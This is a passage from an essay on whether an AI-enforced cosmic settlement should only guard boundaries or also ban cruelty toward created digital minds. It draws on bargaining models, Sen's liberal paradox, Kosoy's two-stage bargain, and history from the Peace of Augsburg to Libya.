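Roko replied that this assumes the system allows threats. But a rule against threats wouldn't help the victims if the ten simply wanted them dead. Roko also argued that a majority determined to destroy everyone else would have used its power to stop the system from being built. Cederborg answered that people might not risk a fight beforehand over something they would gladly do once they could do it without risk.

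The parties could restrict the mechanism to torture, so that nobody could use it against an ordinary life. They would then need to define torture and find a way to check for it, which is most of what a ban requires. With both in place, they would have little reason to make rescuers pay to stop the torture, or to let it continue whenever no rescuer could afford the price.

### Minds with nothing to offer

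As in Kosoy's bargain, created minds would get only the protection that existing parties were willing to give something up for. The 24 units in the extortion example measure the second party's distress, and the suffering of the simulated people is not in the table. Tomasik accepts that parties with more power get more of what they want from a compromise. Created minds bring no power of their own to the bargain, even if a party gives every creature equal weight in its own preferences.

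Forethought is optimistic that others will bargain on behalf of digital minds. Even if most people care little about these minds, a minority that does care could buy large improvements wherever they are cheap. This might work well against careless cruelty. If a painful training method saves an owner 1 per cent of its computing costs, sympathisers need only offer slightly more than that. Bargaining works much less well in the opening case, where the first party wants its simulated people to suffer and can't sell their relief without giving up the purpose of the simulation.

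Sympathisers also have to find out that something is wrong. Forethought observes that much past moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and argued their own case. Chickens can't do this, and an owner could design digital minds that never complain. Even well-informed sympathisers may each wait for somebody else to pay, since a payment by any one of them would relieve the others' concern too.

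Owners might also bargain at the expense of created minds. Ord acknowledges that moral trade guarantees an improvement only by the standards of those who make it. The second party might agree to stop auditing the first party's simulations if the first party stopped complaining about its actors. Both would have what they wanted, and the enforcer would uphold the contract.

Giving created minds their own resources wouldn't solve the problem by itself. A simulated prisoner with an endowment but no right to leave could offer everything it had to make the punishment stop. Its owner would then have a reason to torture it even if the owner didn't enjoy cruelty, and a reason to create more prisoners whenever somebody else would provide their endowments.

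## Whether internal rules gain or lose signatories

Unlike a private contract, which needs only two parties, the settlement has to satisfy enough parties to be worth enforcing. Supporters of a boundaries-only mandate can argue that it should attract the most signatories, because each extra rule gives somebody a new reason to refuse. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* argues similarly that some version of its AI should be acceptable to every powerful country on Earth, because the AI would do little besides keep the peace. One reader thought even this asked too much, because no major nation would give up invasion as a last resort.

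But leaving a rule out can also drive parties away. According to the same proposal, China might sign only if the mandate exempts military action against Taiwan. That exemption would give Taiwan's friends a reason not to sign.

### Three parties and two possible rules

Suppose A, B and C are negotiating. Each signs only if the settlement leaves it at least as well off as its fallback, which counts as 0 for all of them. A wants to punish simulated people, as the first party did in the opening case. B does not care what A does inside A's territory. C values its own territory at 20, but A's cruelty would leave it 24 worse off.

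| Settlement | A | B | C | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries only | 12 | 10 | −4 | C |
| Ban on cruelty | −1 | 10 | 20 | A |
| Ban on cruelty, and C pays A 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Neither rule gets all three signatures by itself. A ban gets them if C also gives A something worth between 1 and 20. Below 1, A would rather let the talks fail, and above 20, C would.

A could instead pay C at least 4 to tolerate the cruelty. But A values the cruelty at 13 and C values ending it at 24, so a ban would raise their combined total by 11. Whatever A offered C for its tolerance, both would do better under a ban with the right payment between them. C might also refuse on principle to take money for tolerating torture.

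Changing one number can make either rule the more popular one. If A's cruelty lowers C's payoff by only 15, C gets 5 from a boundaries-only settlement and all three sign it, while A still refuses a ban. If the cruelty lowers C's payoff by 24, but A cares little about it and would get 10 without it, C still refuses the boundaries-only settlement and all three sign the ban.

To state the general condition, let *v* be what a party's own territory is worth to it when nobody is cruel, measured from its fallback. Let *g* be what A gains from cruelty, and *h* what that cruelty costs C. Without payments, everyone signs

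- a boundaries-only settlement if *v*<sub>A</sub> + *g*, *v*<sub>B</sub> and *v*<sub>C</sub> − *h* are all at least 0;
- a ban if *v*<sub>A</sub>, *v*<sub>B</sub> and *v*<sub>C</sub> are all at least 0.

If the parties can pay each other, all three can sign as long as their gains add up to at least 0 under one of the rules. The total is larger under the ban whenever *h* is greater than *g*. So a ban loses A's signature when the settlement is worthwhile for A only if cruelty is allowed, and it wins C's signature when cruelty in other shares would cancel all of C's expected gains.

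Most people probably resemble B. If Kosoy is right that they care little about distant events, *h* is small for them. Few of them want to torture anyone, so *g* is small too. They would then sign either settlement, and the ban's effect on signatures would depend on a minority with strong views.

B might still object to the inspections. Forethought acknowledges that its nightwatchman could conflict with some people's ideas of freedom, self-determination or privacy. If B valued the privacy it lost to torture checks at more than 10, it would refuse the ban even though it never wanted to hurt anybody. A boundaries-only enforcer would also have to inspect large factories and launch sites, so only the additional inspections count against the ban. But because there are so many parties like B, the ban could lose more signatures from them than from the torturers.

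### What happens if nobody reaches a deal

The example sets everyone's fallback at 0, but if the talks fail, A may seize some territory anyway and torture people there. Suppose this prospect lowers C's fallback to −10. C would then sign the boundaries-only settlement, even though it still gets −4, because refusing would not stop the torture. Opponents of cruelty have a strong bargaining position only if A needs the settlement in order to be cruel, or if they can threaten A with something it wants to avoid.

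A rule already in force also changes the fallback. A and B might launch a boundaries-only enforcer without C, or C might have signed before it learned what A intended. In either case, A would have 12 without any further agreement, so it would not accept a ban for less than 13. The table shows what C would give up if A and C split the gain from a deal equally.

| If A and C make no deal | Payments both would accept | Payment with an equal split | A ends with | C ends with |
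|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no settlement | 1 to 20 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| The enforcer guards boundaries only | 13 to 24 | 18.5 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| The enforcer bans cruelty | None needed | 0 | −1 | 20 |

A gives up cruelty in every row. If a ban already exists, A could try to buy an exemption, but the exemption is worth 13 to A and C would want 24 for it. If the two can bargain easily, the default rule determines who pays. If they can't, because they don't trust each other or C has no resources to spare, the default also determines whether the torture happens.

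This is a problem for anyone who wants to start with a boundaries-only mandate and discuss bans later. Starting that way leaves C 8 units worse off than settling everything at once, and C can foresee this. A reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* made the related point that the major powers might object to any new fallback that leaves them worse off than they expect to be without the AI. The reader thought a compromise might be possible if the gains were large enough. But the powers might then have to decide difficult questions at the start, and the appeal of a minimal mandate was that it let them postpone such questions.

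### The prude, the lewd and the book

Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that private spheres can conflict with unanimous agreement when people have preferences about each other's private choices. He starts with harmless cases. You should be free to have pink walls even if most of the community would like them white, and to sleep on your belly even if a majority is "nosey enough" to feel that you must sleep on your back.

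His best-known example is about a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's once-banned novel. As Econlib recounts it, Mr Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Mr Lewd read it. Mr Lewd would most like Mr Prude to read it, would otherwise choose to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it.

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, lists three conditions that Sen showed to be inconsistent:

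- Each person decides at least one matter in their own private sphere.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society does too. Economists call this the Pareto principle, which is where the word "Paretian" comes from.
- The method works for any preferences people might have.

In the example, each man's private sphere covers whether he reads the book himself, and the three conditions rule out every outcome.

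| Outcome | What should replace it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads the book | Nobody reads it | Prude decides what Prude reads, and he would rather not |
| Nobody reads the book | Lewd reads it | Lewd decides what Lewd reads, and he would like to |
| Lewd reads the book | Prude reads it | Both men prefer this |

The choices form a cycle because each man cares what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude would not, and neither would want anything different.

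A boundaries-only mandate lets each party decide everything that happens inside its own territory. Sen's theorem implies that if the parties also have preferences about what happens in each other's territory, they can make choices that leave all of them worse off by their own standards. The second party's mocking actors and the practice it objected to in the first party's territory were an example, since each side would have given up its own habit to end the other's. A ban may not remove the conflict, because the parties will still have preferences about whatever it doesn't cover in each other's territory.

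The two men could escape the paradox by contract, with Prude promising to read the book and Lewd promising to leave it alone. Neither would lose his freedom, because each would have used it to make the promise. But once they had signed, Prude would rather put the book down and Lewd would rather pick it up, so somebody would have to watch them both. Alternatively, they could require unanimity only when choosing the rules, and let each man do as he likes within them. That would protect their spheres but leave them with an outcome that both dislike. According to Zamora Bonilla, Chung proved in 2019 that individual rights can conflict with the Pareto principle even under more sophisticated assumptions.

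The theorem doesn't settle what belongs in a private sphere. Stanford counts a preference as nosy if it concerns outcomes for other people, whether it aims to protect or control them. By that definition, C's objection to torture is as nosy as Prude's objection to Lewd's reading. But torture makes A's simulated people suffer, whereas painting a wall pink doesn't harm the wall. C can therefore accept the proof and still deny that torturing someone is a private matter.

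### Kosoy's two-stage bargain

Kosoy's procedure for private utopias tries to give everyone a secure private sphere first and to let them trade over nosy preferences afterwards. It assumes that each person *i* has a utility function *u*, which gives every possible future a number for how much that person likes it. The number can depend on *x*<sub>i</sub>, which is everything *i* experiences, on *x*<sub>−i</sub>, which is everything the other people experience, and on *y*, which is whatever else *i* cares about but nobody in the bargain can observe directly. Kosoy then defines a "denosing operator" *D*<sub>i</sub>:

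(*D*<sub>i</sub>*u*)(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>−i</sub>, *y*) = max<sub>*x*′</sub> *u*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*′, *y*)

On the right, *x*′ replaces the other people's real experiences, and the maximum picks whichever *x*′ person *i* would like best. The operator therefore scores each future as if *i* had got every wish about other people's experiences, so those wishes no longer affect the comparison between futures.

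In the first stage, an AI works out a fair bargain over these modified preferences, with everyone's death as the fallback. It then calculates how much each person would like the result according to their real preferences, and uses those values as the fallback for the second stage. In that stage, it works out a bargain over the real preferences, so people can give up something in their own utopias in return for changes in other people's.

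The first stage is meant to protect a person a crowd wants to punish. It modifies each crowd member's preferences as if the victim were already suffering, so the crowd gains nothing by asking for that suffering. The victim still prefers a pleasant life, and the first bargain can provide one. In the second stage, the crowd would have to offer the victim something better in exchange for suffering.

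This protection matters most if the AI uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains. Suppose hurting one hated person would raise a million other people's gains by a thousandth of one per cent each. Their product would grow by a factor of 1.00001<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 22,000, so the formula would favour hurting the hated person even if that cut their gain to a ten-thousandth of what it was. Kosoy preferred the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which measures each person's gain as a proportion of the most that person could have hoped for and makes the smallest proportion as large as possible. Under that formula, a million tiny gains can't outweigh one large loss, although Kosoy acknowledged that it might work badly if some people could gain enormously more than others.

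In the three-party example, the outcome depends on why C objects to A's cruelty. Suppose C is disgusted that A enjoys it. A's enjoyment is one of A's experiences, so the operator removes C's objection and the first bargain lets A go ahead. If everyone keeps their own territory at that stage, A enters the second stage with 12 and C with −4. C must then give up at least 13, just as if a boundaries-only settlement were already in force. C might give up more than 20 and end up with a future it considers worse than everyone's death, because the first stage uses only people's modified preferences to protect them from such a future.

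But suppose C objects because the simulated people suffer. They weren't alive when the AI was launched, so they aren't parties to the bargain, and their experiences belong to *y*, which the operator leaves unchanged. C's objection then counts from the start, and A can't demand as much. The procedure therefore gives more weight to concern for created minds than to disgust at a neighbour's pleasures.

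### Copies inside someone else's experience

The formula assumes that one person's experiences can stay fixed while another's change. This is impossible in the commenter's case of someone who wants to live through an enemy's suffering in every detail, because that experience contains a copy of the enemy. If the copy belongs to the hater's sphere, the first bargain gives the hater a right to its suffering. The enemy can object in the second stage but can't do anything if the hater refuses to trade. If the copy belongs to the enemy's sphere, the hater gets a terrible bargain. In the commenter's example, someone who wants to experience Hitler suffering instead experiences Hitler's wildest fantasies coming true.

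Kosoy hoped to solve this with a version of the operator that treats the running of other people's minds as outside the hater's concerns. Almost anything would then count as fulfilling the wish to watch the enemy suffer. But the commenter suspected that the hater could describe the target indirectly, for example by asking for an experience that comes with strong evidence that the sufferer is the enemy. A rule that blocked every such description might also block many harmless wishes involving other people.

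The commenter also imagined someone who clones themselves ten billion times and has every clone turn into a suffering copy of the enemy. Each clone starts as a consenting copy of its creator, so a rule based only on whose copy it was at first would not account for the change. If future minds grow by absorbing smaller ones, a person who signs the settlement today could later be one part of a larger mind, which makes it even harder to say where anyone's private sphere ends.

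### Lying about what is worse than death

A bargain also depends on preferences that the parties have reasons to misreport. Kosoy suggested giving each person an AI lawyer to present their case, so that nobody would do badly because they negotiate poorly. Another commenter replied that the lawyers would have the same incentive to lie as their clients. A lawyer could claim that the client considered some acceptable outcomes worse than death, which would remove those outcomes from the bargain and leave only ones the client liked better.

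Suppose A says it needs at least 15 to accept a ban, and C says it can't pay more than 8. A would really accept as little as 1, and C would really pay up to 20, so a payment of 10 would have suited both, but their stated limits rule out a deal. Each lawyer would weigh the chance of a better bargain against the risk of collapse. The commenter concluded that there would always be some chance that everyone dies, because each side would ignore part of the damage its lies could do to the others. If the real fallback were milder than death, the lawyers would have less to fear and would lie more.

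Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution and said an AI could instead inspect uploaded minds, use perfect lie detectors, or learn people's values from how they behaved before they had a reason to lie. Lie detectors might not catch people who deceive themselves, and records of that earlier behavior may not contain enough information about what somebody would want from a galaxy. Compensating A for its restraint makes the problem worse, because it also rewards extortionists who pretend to have A's tastes.

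### Futures that each side counts as worse than nothing

Dividing space works best when the parties want different parts of it. *Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 essay, describes a future in which Earth and its surroundings serve ordinary human values, and distant galaxies serve more exotic ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. In its example, the ordinary side values everything nearby at 100 and everything distant at 1, and the exotic side does the reverse. Each side gets 50.5 if they split both regions equally, but 100 if each takes the region it values more.

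The example contains no nosy preferences. Suppose the ordinary side hates what the exotic side does with distant galaxies, and so loses *k* if the exotic side gets all of them and half of *k* if it gets half. The ordinary side's payoff is then 50.5 − *k*/2 with the equal split and 100 − *k* with the specialised one. It still does better with the specialised split if *k* is below 99. If *k* is above 101, even the equal split is worse for it than nothing. So the ordinary side can disapprove strongly and still prefer the specialised split, unless its disapproval is about as large as the value it places on everything near home.

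A reader of the essay thought such horrors were the real difficulty. One person might see the natural world as a pit of suffering, while another sees life in an environment managed entirely by AI as torture for everyone in it, and the reader said these two can't compromise. The author replied that this is a claim about the values people happen to hold, and that people who worry about suffering in nature, such as Tomasik, usually care about its scale, so they would be far more interested in distant galaxies than in Earth.

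Suppose one person loves nature and another mainly wants to reduce the total amount of suffering. If the nature lover wants only Earth's wilderness, the two could agree to leave Earth wild and create no suffering animals anywhere else. This agreement doesn't work if the nature lover wants jungles in a billion galaxies, because the other person cares about scale and would find that much worse than a wild Earth. Separate territories wouldn't satisfy the second person either, since they care about the suffering in all of them.

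Suppose two parties each value their own territory at 20 and the other's at −30. A settlement that only sets boundaries gives each of them −10. Payments can't help, because the total is −20 and a payment only moves the loss from one party to the other. The parties need to change what happens inside the territories. If each could remove what horrifies the other by giving up 12, both would get 8 and might sign a pair of internal rules. If each had to give up 25, both would get −5, and there would be no deal that both preferred to an empty universe.

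They might still sign if their fallback isn't an empty universe. If a scramble for space would produce the same horrors and also waste resources, both might expect −25 from it and accept −10. Kosoy's first stage uses a fallback in which everyone dies, which gives people who fear suffering a much better reason to refuse. Kosoy also mentioned a fallback in which one person chosen at random gets the future. The chance of A winning would make C more willing to compromise, but it would also let A ask for more.

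Some conflicts are about one particular place, so having more galaxies to divide would not resolve them. *Stratified Utopia* gives the example of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. Some people would grieve if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple there, and others would grieve if builders tore down the Al-Aqsa Mosque to clear the site. The essay gives only a 45 per cent chance that ordinary and exotic values will still call for different resources when the division takes place.

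### Whether to exclude extreme parties

Among ten billion people, if one in a million would refuse any settlement that banned torture and another one in a million would refuse any that didn't, each group would have 10,000 members. If everyone had a veto, no treaty could pass unless one group accepted payments to sign. Kosoy thought bargaining among literally everyone might require leaving out some people whose demands would ruin it for the rest. Another commenter thought it almost certainly would.

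A rule that excludes whoever prevents agreement doesn't determine whom to exclude. In the three-party example, B and C can agree on a ban if A is left out, and A and B can agree to enforce boundaries alone if C is left out. The parties could exclude people who want others to suffer, which would remove A and keep C. But that is a moral judgement about A's wishes, and parties who can agree on it already accept most of the argument for a ban.

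A test of reasonableness wouldn't do much better. One commenter expected unusual moral views to be common among highly intelligent people, since many of those views take some argument to reach. The commenter's example was a strong form of antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. After careful reflection, some of its supporters might give up everything for a world with no people and therefore no suffering.

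Kosoy's two-stage procedure reduces the need to exclude anyone, because the first stage sets aside most wishes about other people. For extreme cases, Kosoy suggested a stronger operator that also chooses the best possible *y*, so that the bargain considers only what a person experiences. Someone treated this way would have no influence over anyone else's utopia but would still get a private one, which is much better than being denied a territory. The operator can't apply to everybody, because then no one's preferences would affect *y*, so somebody must decide who gets the ordinary version.

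That choice matters a great deal to created minds, whose suffering is part of *y*. Kosoy was willing to use the stronger operator on committed negative utilitarians, despite the commenter's worry about filtering out altruists. But under that rule, C would lose its say about A's simulated people because it cared so much about them, while A's wish to hurt them would still count as a wish about its own experiences. A more balanced rule would also remove A's influence over other minds, including the ones it creates, which would amount to a ban.

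A party excluded from the bargain also keeps its weapons. If A is weak, B and C can adopt a ban and ignore A's refusal. If A could start a war in which C would lose more than 1 unit, C would do better to give A the least it would accept, provided C could find out what that was. Likewise, if C is powerful, a boundaries-only settlement that ignores its opposition to torture might not last long enough to protect anyone's boundaries. Whether a ban gains or loses signatories therefore depends less on how many people hold each view than on how much harm each side could do by staying out.

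## What happened under past settlements that left rulers free at home

Rulers have often made peace by agreeing not to interfere in how each treated their own subjects. The reader who defended *AI 2040*'s short list of bans in July 2026 appealed to that history, claiming that religious toleration had outperformed most other deals. The reader thought the most obvious alternative was an all-out fight over whose culture would shape the future.

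Another reader thought the record was less clear, citing Afghanistan. Women, half the population, suffered terribly because American forces left in 2021. But staying would have prolonged a war that killed about 176,000 people in Afghanistan over twenty years, according to Brown University's Costs of War project. The two readers were partly counting different people. A settlement can keep the peace among the rulers who sign it and still be very bad for their subjects, so its record has to include what happens to both groups.

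### The Peace of Augsburg

By the early 1550s, Lutheran princes in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose federation of German territories under an elected emperor, had recently fought two wars against the Catholic emperor. The Peace of Augsburg (1555) let most princes choose between the two faiths for their own lands. In German History in Documents and Images' translation, *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, the rulers promise not to make war on one another over religion or take another ruler's subjects under their protection in matters of faith. A similar clause would have barred the second party in the opening case from protecting the simulated people.

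Under the Peace of Augsburg, subjects who disagreed with their ruler's faith could sell their property and move away with their families. They first had to pay off their taxes and buy their freedom from servile obligations, and lords kept their customary right to compensation, according to the clause reprinted in German History Intersections' *Ius emigrandi of the Religious Peace of Augsburg (1555)*. A serf who couldn't pay might therefore have been unable to leave.

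The peace also included a little internal protection. Where Catholics and Lutherans both already had congregations in an imperial city, neither side could abolish the other's worship. The treaty excluded all other faiths, so Calvinists and Anabaptists had no such protection.

The Empire then avoided a general religious war for 63 years, which supports the first reader's claim. *Augsburger Religionsfrieden 1555*, a scholarly chapter on the treaty, credits it with ending decades of conflict but also traces many later conflicts to its omissions and ambiguities. Some were about who owned what. The negotiators couldn't agree on what should happen when a Catholic bishop who ruled a territory became a Protestant, so King Ferdinand decreed that the bishop must give it up. In 1582 the archbishop of Cologne converted and tried to keep his territory, and Spanish and Bavarian troops spent years driving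 him and his supporters out.

Other conflicts began with how rulers treated their subjects. In 1606 Lutherans in the city of Donauwörth attacked a Catholic procession. The emperor outlawed the city, and the Duke of Bavaria occupied it and suppressed Lutheran worship. Protestant princes formed an alliance in 1608, and Catholic princes soon formed their own. In 1618 Protestant nobles in Bohemia rebelled because they believed royal officials were violating a charter of religious freedom. They offered the crown to a Calvinist prince from the Rhineland, and the Thirty Years' War spread across Germany and killed millions of people.

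Under a rule that enforced boundaries and nothing else, the suppression of Bohemian Protestants would have been the king's own business. But it couldn't remain an internal matter in practice, because the Protestants had weapons and sympathetic neighbours.

### What Westphalia added

The Peace of Westphalia (1648) reduced rulers' freedom at home, although people often use "Westphalian sovereignty" to mean that this freedom is complete. Subjects who had practised their religion in any part of 1624 could continue to do so, whatever their ruler believed. Those who had not could worship privately at home, attend services nearby and send their children to schools of their own faith elsewhere. Rulers could not keep them out of guilds, hospitals or graveyards because of their religion.

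According to German History in Documents and Images, the treaty ended rulers' right to make subjects conform or leave. One article still mentions subjects whose lord orders them to emigrate, but it lets them keep their property and come back to manage it. So even where the older power survived, subjects lost less by leaving than they had under Augsburg.

The date made agreement much easier, because the negotiators could ask who had been worshipping where in 1624 instead of deciding which form of worship deserved protection. They also agreed that a majority could not outvote the minority on religious questions, which the two sides had to settle by negotiation. Parties that feared an ever-growing moral code might find a fixed date attractive. But a fixed date only works if there is an existing practice to preserve, and minds created after a cosmic settlement would have had no practices on that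 date.

The treaty also allowed outside enforcement. If negotiation failed for three years, the signatories, including France and Sweden, were supposed to help the injured side, with force if necessary. Milton, Axworthy and Simms argue in *Towards a Westphalia for the Middle East* (2018) that this system of guarantees, together with limits on what rulers could do to their subjects, helped keep religious disputes from turning into wars.

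A dispute in the Palatinate, a territory on the Rhine, shows how outside rulers could protect a religious minority. In 1719 the Catholic elector banned the Calvinists' catechism and took over a Heidelberg church that they shared with Catholics. Prussia, Hanover and Hesse-Kassel retaliated by closing Catholic churches in their own lands. The emperor put pressure on the elector, who backed down the next year without a war. It was an ugly way to protect a minority, since the Protestant rulers punished Catholics who had done nothing to Heidelberg's Calvinists.

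It is hard to tell whether the internal protection made the peace last. The Empire had no religious war on the scale of the Thirty Years' War between 1648 and its dissolution in 1806, a period more than twice as long as the peace after Augsburg. But Westphalia also recognised Calvinism, settled who owned the disputed church lands and gave the two religious camps equal standing in imperial institutions. All sides were also exhausted, and the later wars in Europe had more to do with dynasties and trade.

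The protections also had large gaps. The emperor excluded most of his own hereditary lands, and Austrian exiles could go home only if they obeyed the local laws. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg ordered the expulsion of about 20,000 Protestants and gave those without property eight days to leave, although the treaty promised three years. Prussia took most of them in, and no state went to war over the expulsion.

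If peace could survive Salzburg, it did not strictly require protection for subjects. The Palatinate case suggests that protection still helped, because Protestant rulers had a specific breach to complain about and the elector could undo it. Without the treaty, they might have had to choose between abandoning the Calvinists and attacking him. The German record is evidence that a settlement can include some protection for subjects without collapsing, and weaker evidence that it must include any.

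### The American bargain over slavery

The United States Constitution of 1787 is a harder case for live and let live. Most northern states had ended slavery or begun to, while southern economies depended on it. The delegates in Philadelphia avoided the word "slave", but several clauses dealt with slavery.

| Clause | What it did |
|---|---|
| Article I, section 2 | Counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when dividing up seats in the House of Representatives |
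| Article I, section 9 | Stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 |
| Article IV, section 2 | Required the return of people who escaped to another state |
| Article V | Made it impossible to amend the import clause before 1808 |

The Constitution otherwise left slavery to the states. John Rutledge of South Carolina told the convention that the real question was whether the southern states would be "parties to the Union". His warning resembles A's threat to refuse a ban in the bargaining model. It may also have been a bluff. Gary Nash argues in *Race and Revolution* (1990) that Georgia and South Carolina were too weak and exposed to survive alone. If he is right, the northern delegates could have secured those states' agreement with fewer concessions.

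The bargain held the states together for more than seventy years. In that time, the enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in the 1790 census to nearly four million in 1860. Congress banned the import of enslaved people as soon as it could, so most of this growth came from births. Almost none of the people enslaved in 1860 had been alive when the delegates met. Like created minds, they came into existence under a settlement that others had made about them, and that settlement set no limit on their number.

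The three-fifths clause even rewarded slaveholding states for this growth. Garry Wills calculates in *"Negro President"* (2003) that in 1793 those states had 47 seats in the House, instead of the 33 they would have had if only free people had counted. Enslaved people couldn't vote, so their owners helped choose who filled the extra seats. A cosmic settlement that gave parties votes in proportion to the minds in their territories would repeat this mistake.

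The bargain also failed to leave each state to its own affairs. When enslaved people escaped to the North, the Constitution required their return. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 sent federal officials after them and let those officials force bystanders to help. Commissioners earned ten dollars for sending a captive south and five for releasing one. Northerners who had tolerated slavery at a distance now saw the federal government enforce it where they lived.

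Expansion also caused conflict, because Congress had to decide whether to allow slavery in each new territory. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to keep slavery out of the western territories, and he accepted that he had no power over it in the states where it existed. South Carolina seceded anyway, and complained that northern states were refusing to return fugitive slaves. Early in 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently protected slavery in the states, but seven states had already left. The Civil War killed roughly 700,000 soldiers, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865.

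The seemingly overwhelming case against the bargain depends on what would have happened without it. If Georgia and the Carolinas had formed their own country, no northern government could have freed anyone there without invading. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, made a similar point in a speech in Glasgow in 1860. He argued against breaking up the Union because that would put slavery out of reach of the northerners who opposed it.

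Historians also disagree about how much the framers conceded. David Waldstreicher argues in *Slavery's Constitution* (2009) that the Constitution's basic structure protected slavery. Sean Wilentz argues in *No Property in Man* (2018) that the delegates deliberately refused to recognise a right to own people under national law, and that antislavery politicians could later build on this refusal. Drafters of a cosmic settlement could try to leave similar room to act later against practices they tolerate at first, but no amendment would reach the enforcer's most distant copies.

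### Rwanda and Libya

The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states from using force against one another. It also bars the UN from intervening in matters that are "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures to protect international peace. Three years later, the Genocide Convention committed its members to prevent and punish genocide, including by a government against its own people. The ban on force between states and the ban on genocide have coexisted for more than seventy years, and neither has had a reliable enforcer.

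In Rwanda, extremists from the Hutu majority killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days in 1994. A UN force of about 2,500 peacekeepers was already there. In January its commander, Roméo Dallaire, had reported a plan to exterminate Tutsi and proposed to raid the militias' weapons stores. His superiors in New York told him a raid would exceed his mandate. After the killing started and ten Belgian peacekeepers died, the Security Council, on which Rwanda's government then had a seat, cut the force to 270.

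The Rwandan genocide is evidence that a ban on atrocities is not enough by itself. The Genocide Convention already forbade the killing, and the UN Security Council had the legal power to act, but the governments that could have sent troops didn't want to risk them. The genocide ended when a Tutsi-led rebel army won the civil war.

Speed also mattered. Alan Kuperman estimates in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* (2001) that even a large American force, sent as soon as the genocide was evident from abroad, would have saved about 125,000 of the 500,000 Tutsi who died. This fits Forethought's view that an enforcer has to be on the spot. But Dallaire was already there and had three months' warning, and he lacked both the mandate and the strength to act. A boundaries-only enforcer in the first party's galaxy would have enough strength to intervene but would still lack the mandate.

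In 2005, partly because of Rwanda, the UN's members endorsed the "responsibility to protect". They agreed that each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a state manifestly fails to do so, the others are prepared to act through the Security Council, case by case. The Council's permanent members kept their vetoes. The list of crimes is short, like the list in *AI 2040*.

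Libya was the main test. In March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Ten members voted in favour and five abstained, including Russia and China. NATO bombed Gaddafi's forces for seven months, until rebels captured and killed him. Libya later fell into another civil war.

Researchers disagree about whether the intervention saved lives. Kuperman argued in 2013 that it made the war about six times as long and at least seven times as deadly. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee concluded that the government had not checked how serious the threat to civilians was, and that a mission to protect them had drifted into one to change the regime. Supporters can reply that more than half a million people lived in Benghazi, and that nobody can know how many of them a massacre would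 have killed.

The Libya intervention's effect on later cooperation is clearer. In October 2011, Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution on Syria, and the Russian ambassador cited Libya as a reason. The UN's human rights office later estimated that more than 300,000 civilians died in the first ten years of Syria's war. Russia would probably have protected its Syrian ally in any case, but NATO had given it a good argument. If enforcers stretch a narrow mandate, governments may be less willing to sign the next agreement, even if they have no objection to the original rule.

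### Do demanding treaties lose members?

Four cases can't show how often internal rules drive parties away, so studies that cover many treaties are useful here. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom start from the finding that states nearly always obey the treaties they sign. They suspect this is because most treaties require little of them. They measure a treaty's "depth" by how far states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, deeper cooperation makes cheating more tempting, so it needs stronger punishment.

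That paper is about compliance and doesn't count how many states stay out. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, published by the same authors two years later, deals with membership. In its model, a group that begins with the most committed states and admits others gradually ends up with deeper cooperation than one that includes everyone from the start, because the reluctant states have to accept standards they had no part in setting. On this reasoning, parties that want a ban on torture should sign one among themselves first and let others join later. The strategy works only if outsiders have something to gain by joining, and in a scramble for galaxies they might prefer to claim their own.

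In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan used a formal model to challenge the idea that adding members must weaken a treaty. If every member has to adopt the same policy, admitting a reluctant state lowers the common standard. But if members can commit to different levels, the trade-off disappears, because the reluctant state can promise less while the others promise as much as before.

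Letting each party set its own commitments could help with some internal rules. Parties might promise different endowments to the minds they create, and a stingy party wouldn't have to keep a generous one from offering more. It doesn't help much with torture, because a party that wanted to be cruel could choose its own level of cruelty, and there would be no ban where one was most needed.

*Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn, Koubi and Spilker, 2013) tested the trade-off on more than 200 global environmental agreements, examining how their design affected whether countries joined. Specific obligations reduced participation, but provisions for monitoring and enforcement did not. Offers of assistance increased participation substantially, and procedures for settling disputes also tended to help. The result fits the bargaining model,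 in which a side payment could win back a party that disliked a ban. But even the strictest environmental treaty has far weaker enforcement than a superintelligence in every star system could provide.

Human rights treaties are a closer comparison because they limit what governments do at home. States can join many of these treaties with reservations that exempt them from particular obligations. Rwanda joined the Genocide Convention in 1975 but refused to let the International Court of Justice hear disputes over it, and the United States attached a similar condition in 1988. In *Qualified Ratification* (2007), Eric Neumayer found that liberal democracies attached more reservations and similar declarations to the core human rights treaties than other states did. One explanation is that democracies expect their courts to enforce what they sign, so they read the terms more carefully.

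James Vreeland found in *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008) that dictatorships that practised torture were more likely to join the UN Convention against Torture than dictatorships that didn't. He explains this by opposition parties. Where a dictator tolerates them, more people challenge the regime and are tortured, but the parties also have enough influence to demand concessions, and signing a treaty is a concession that is easy to grant.

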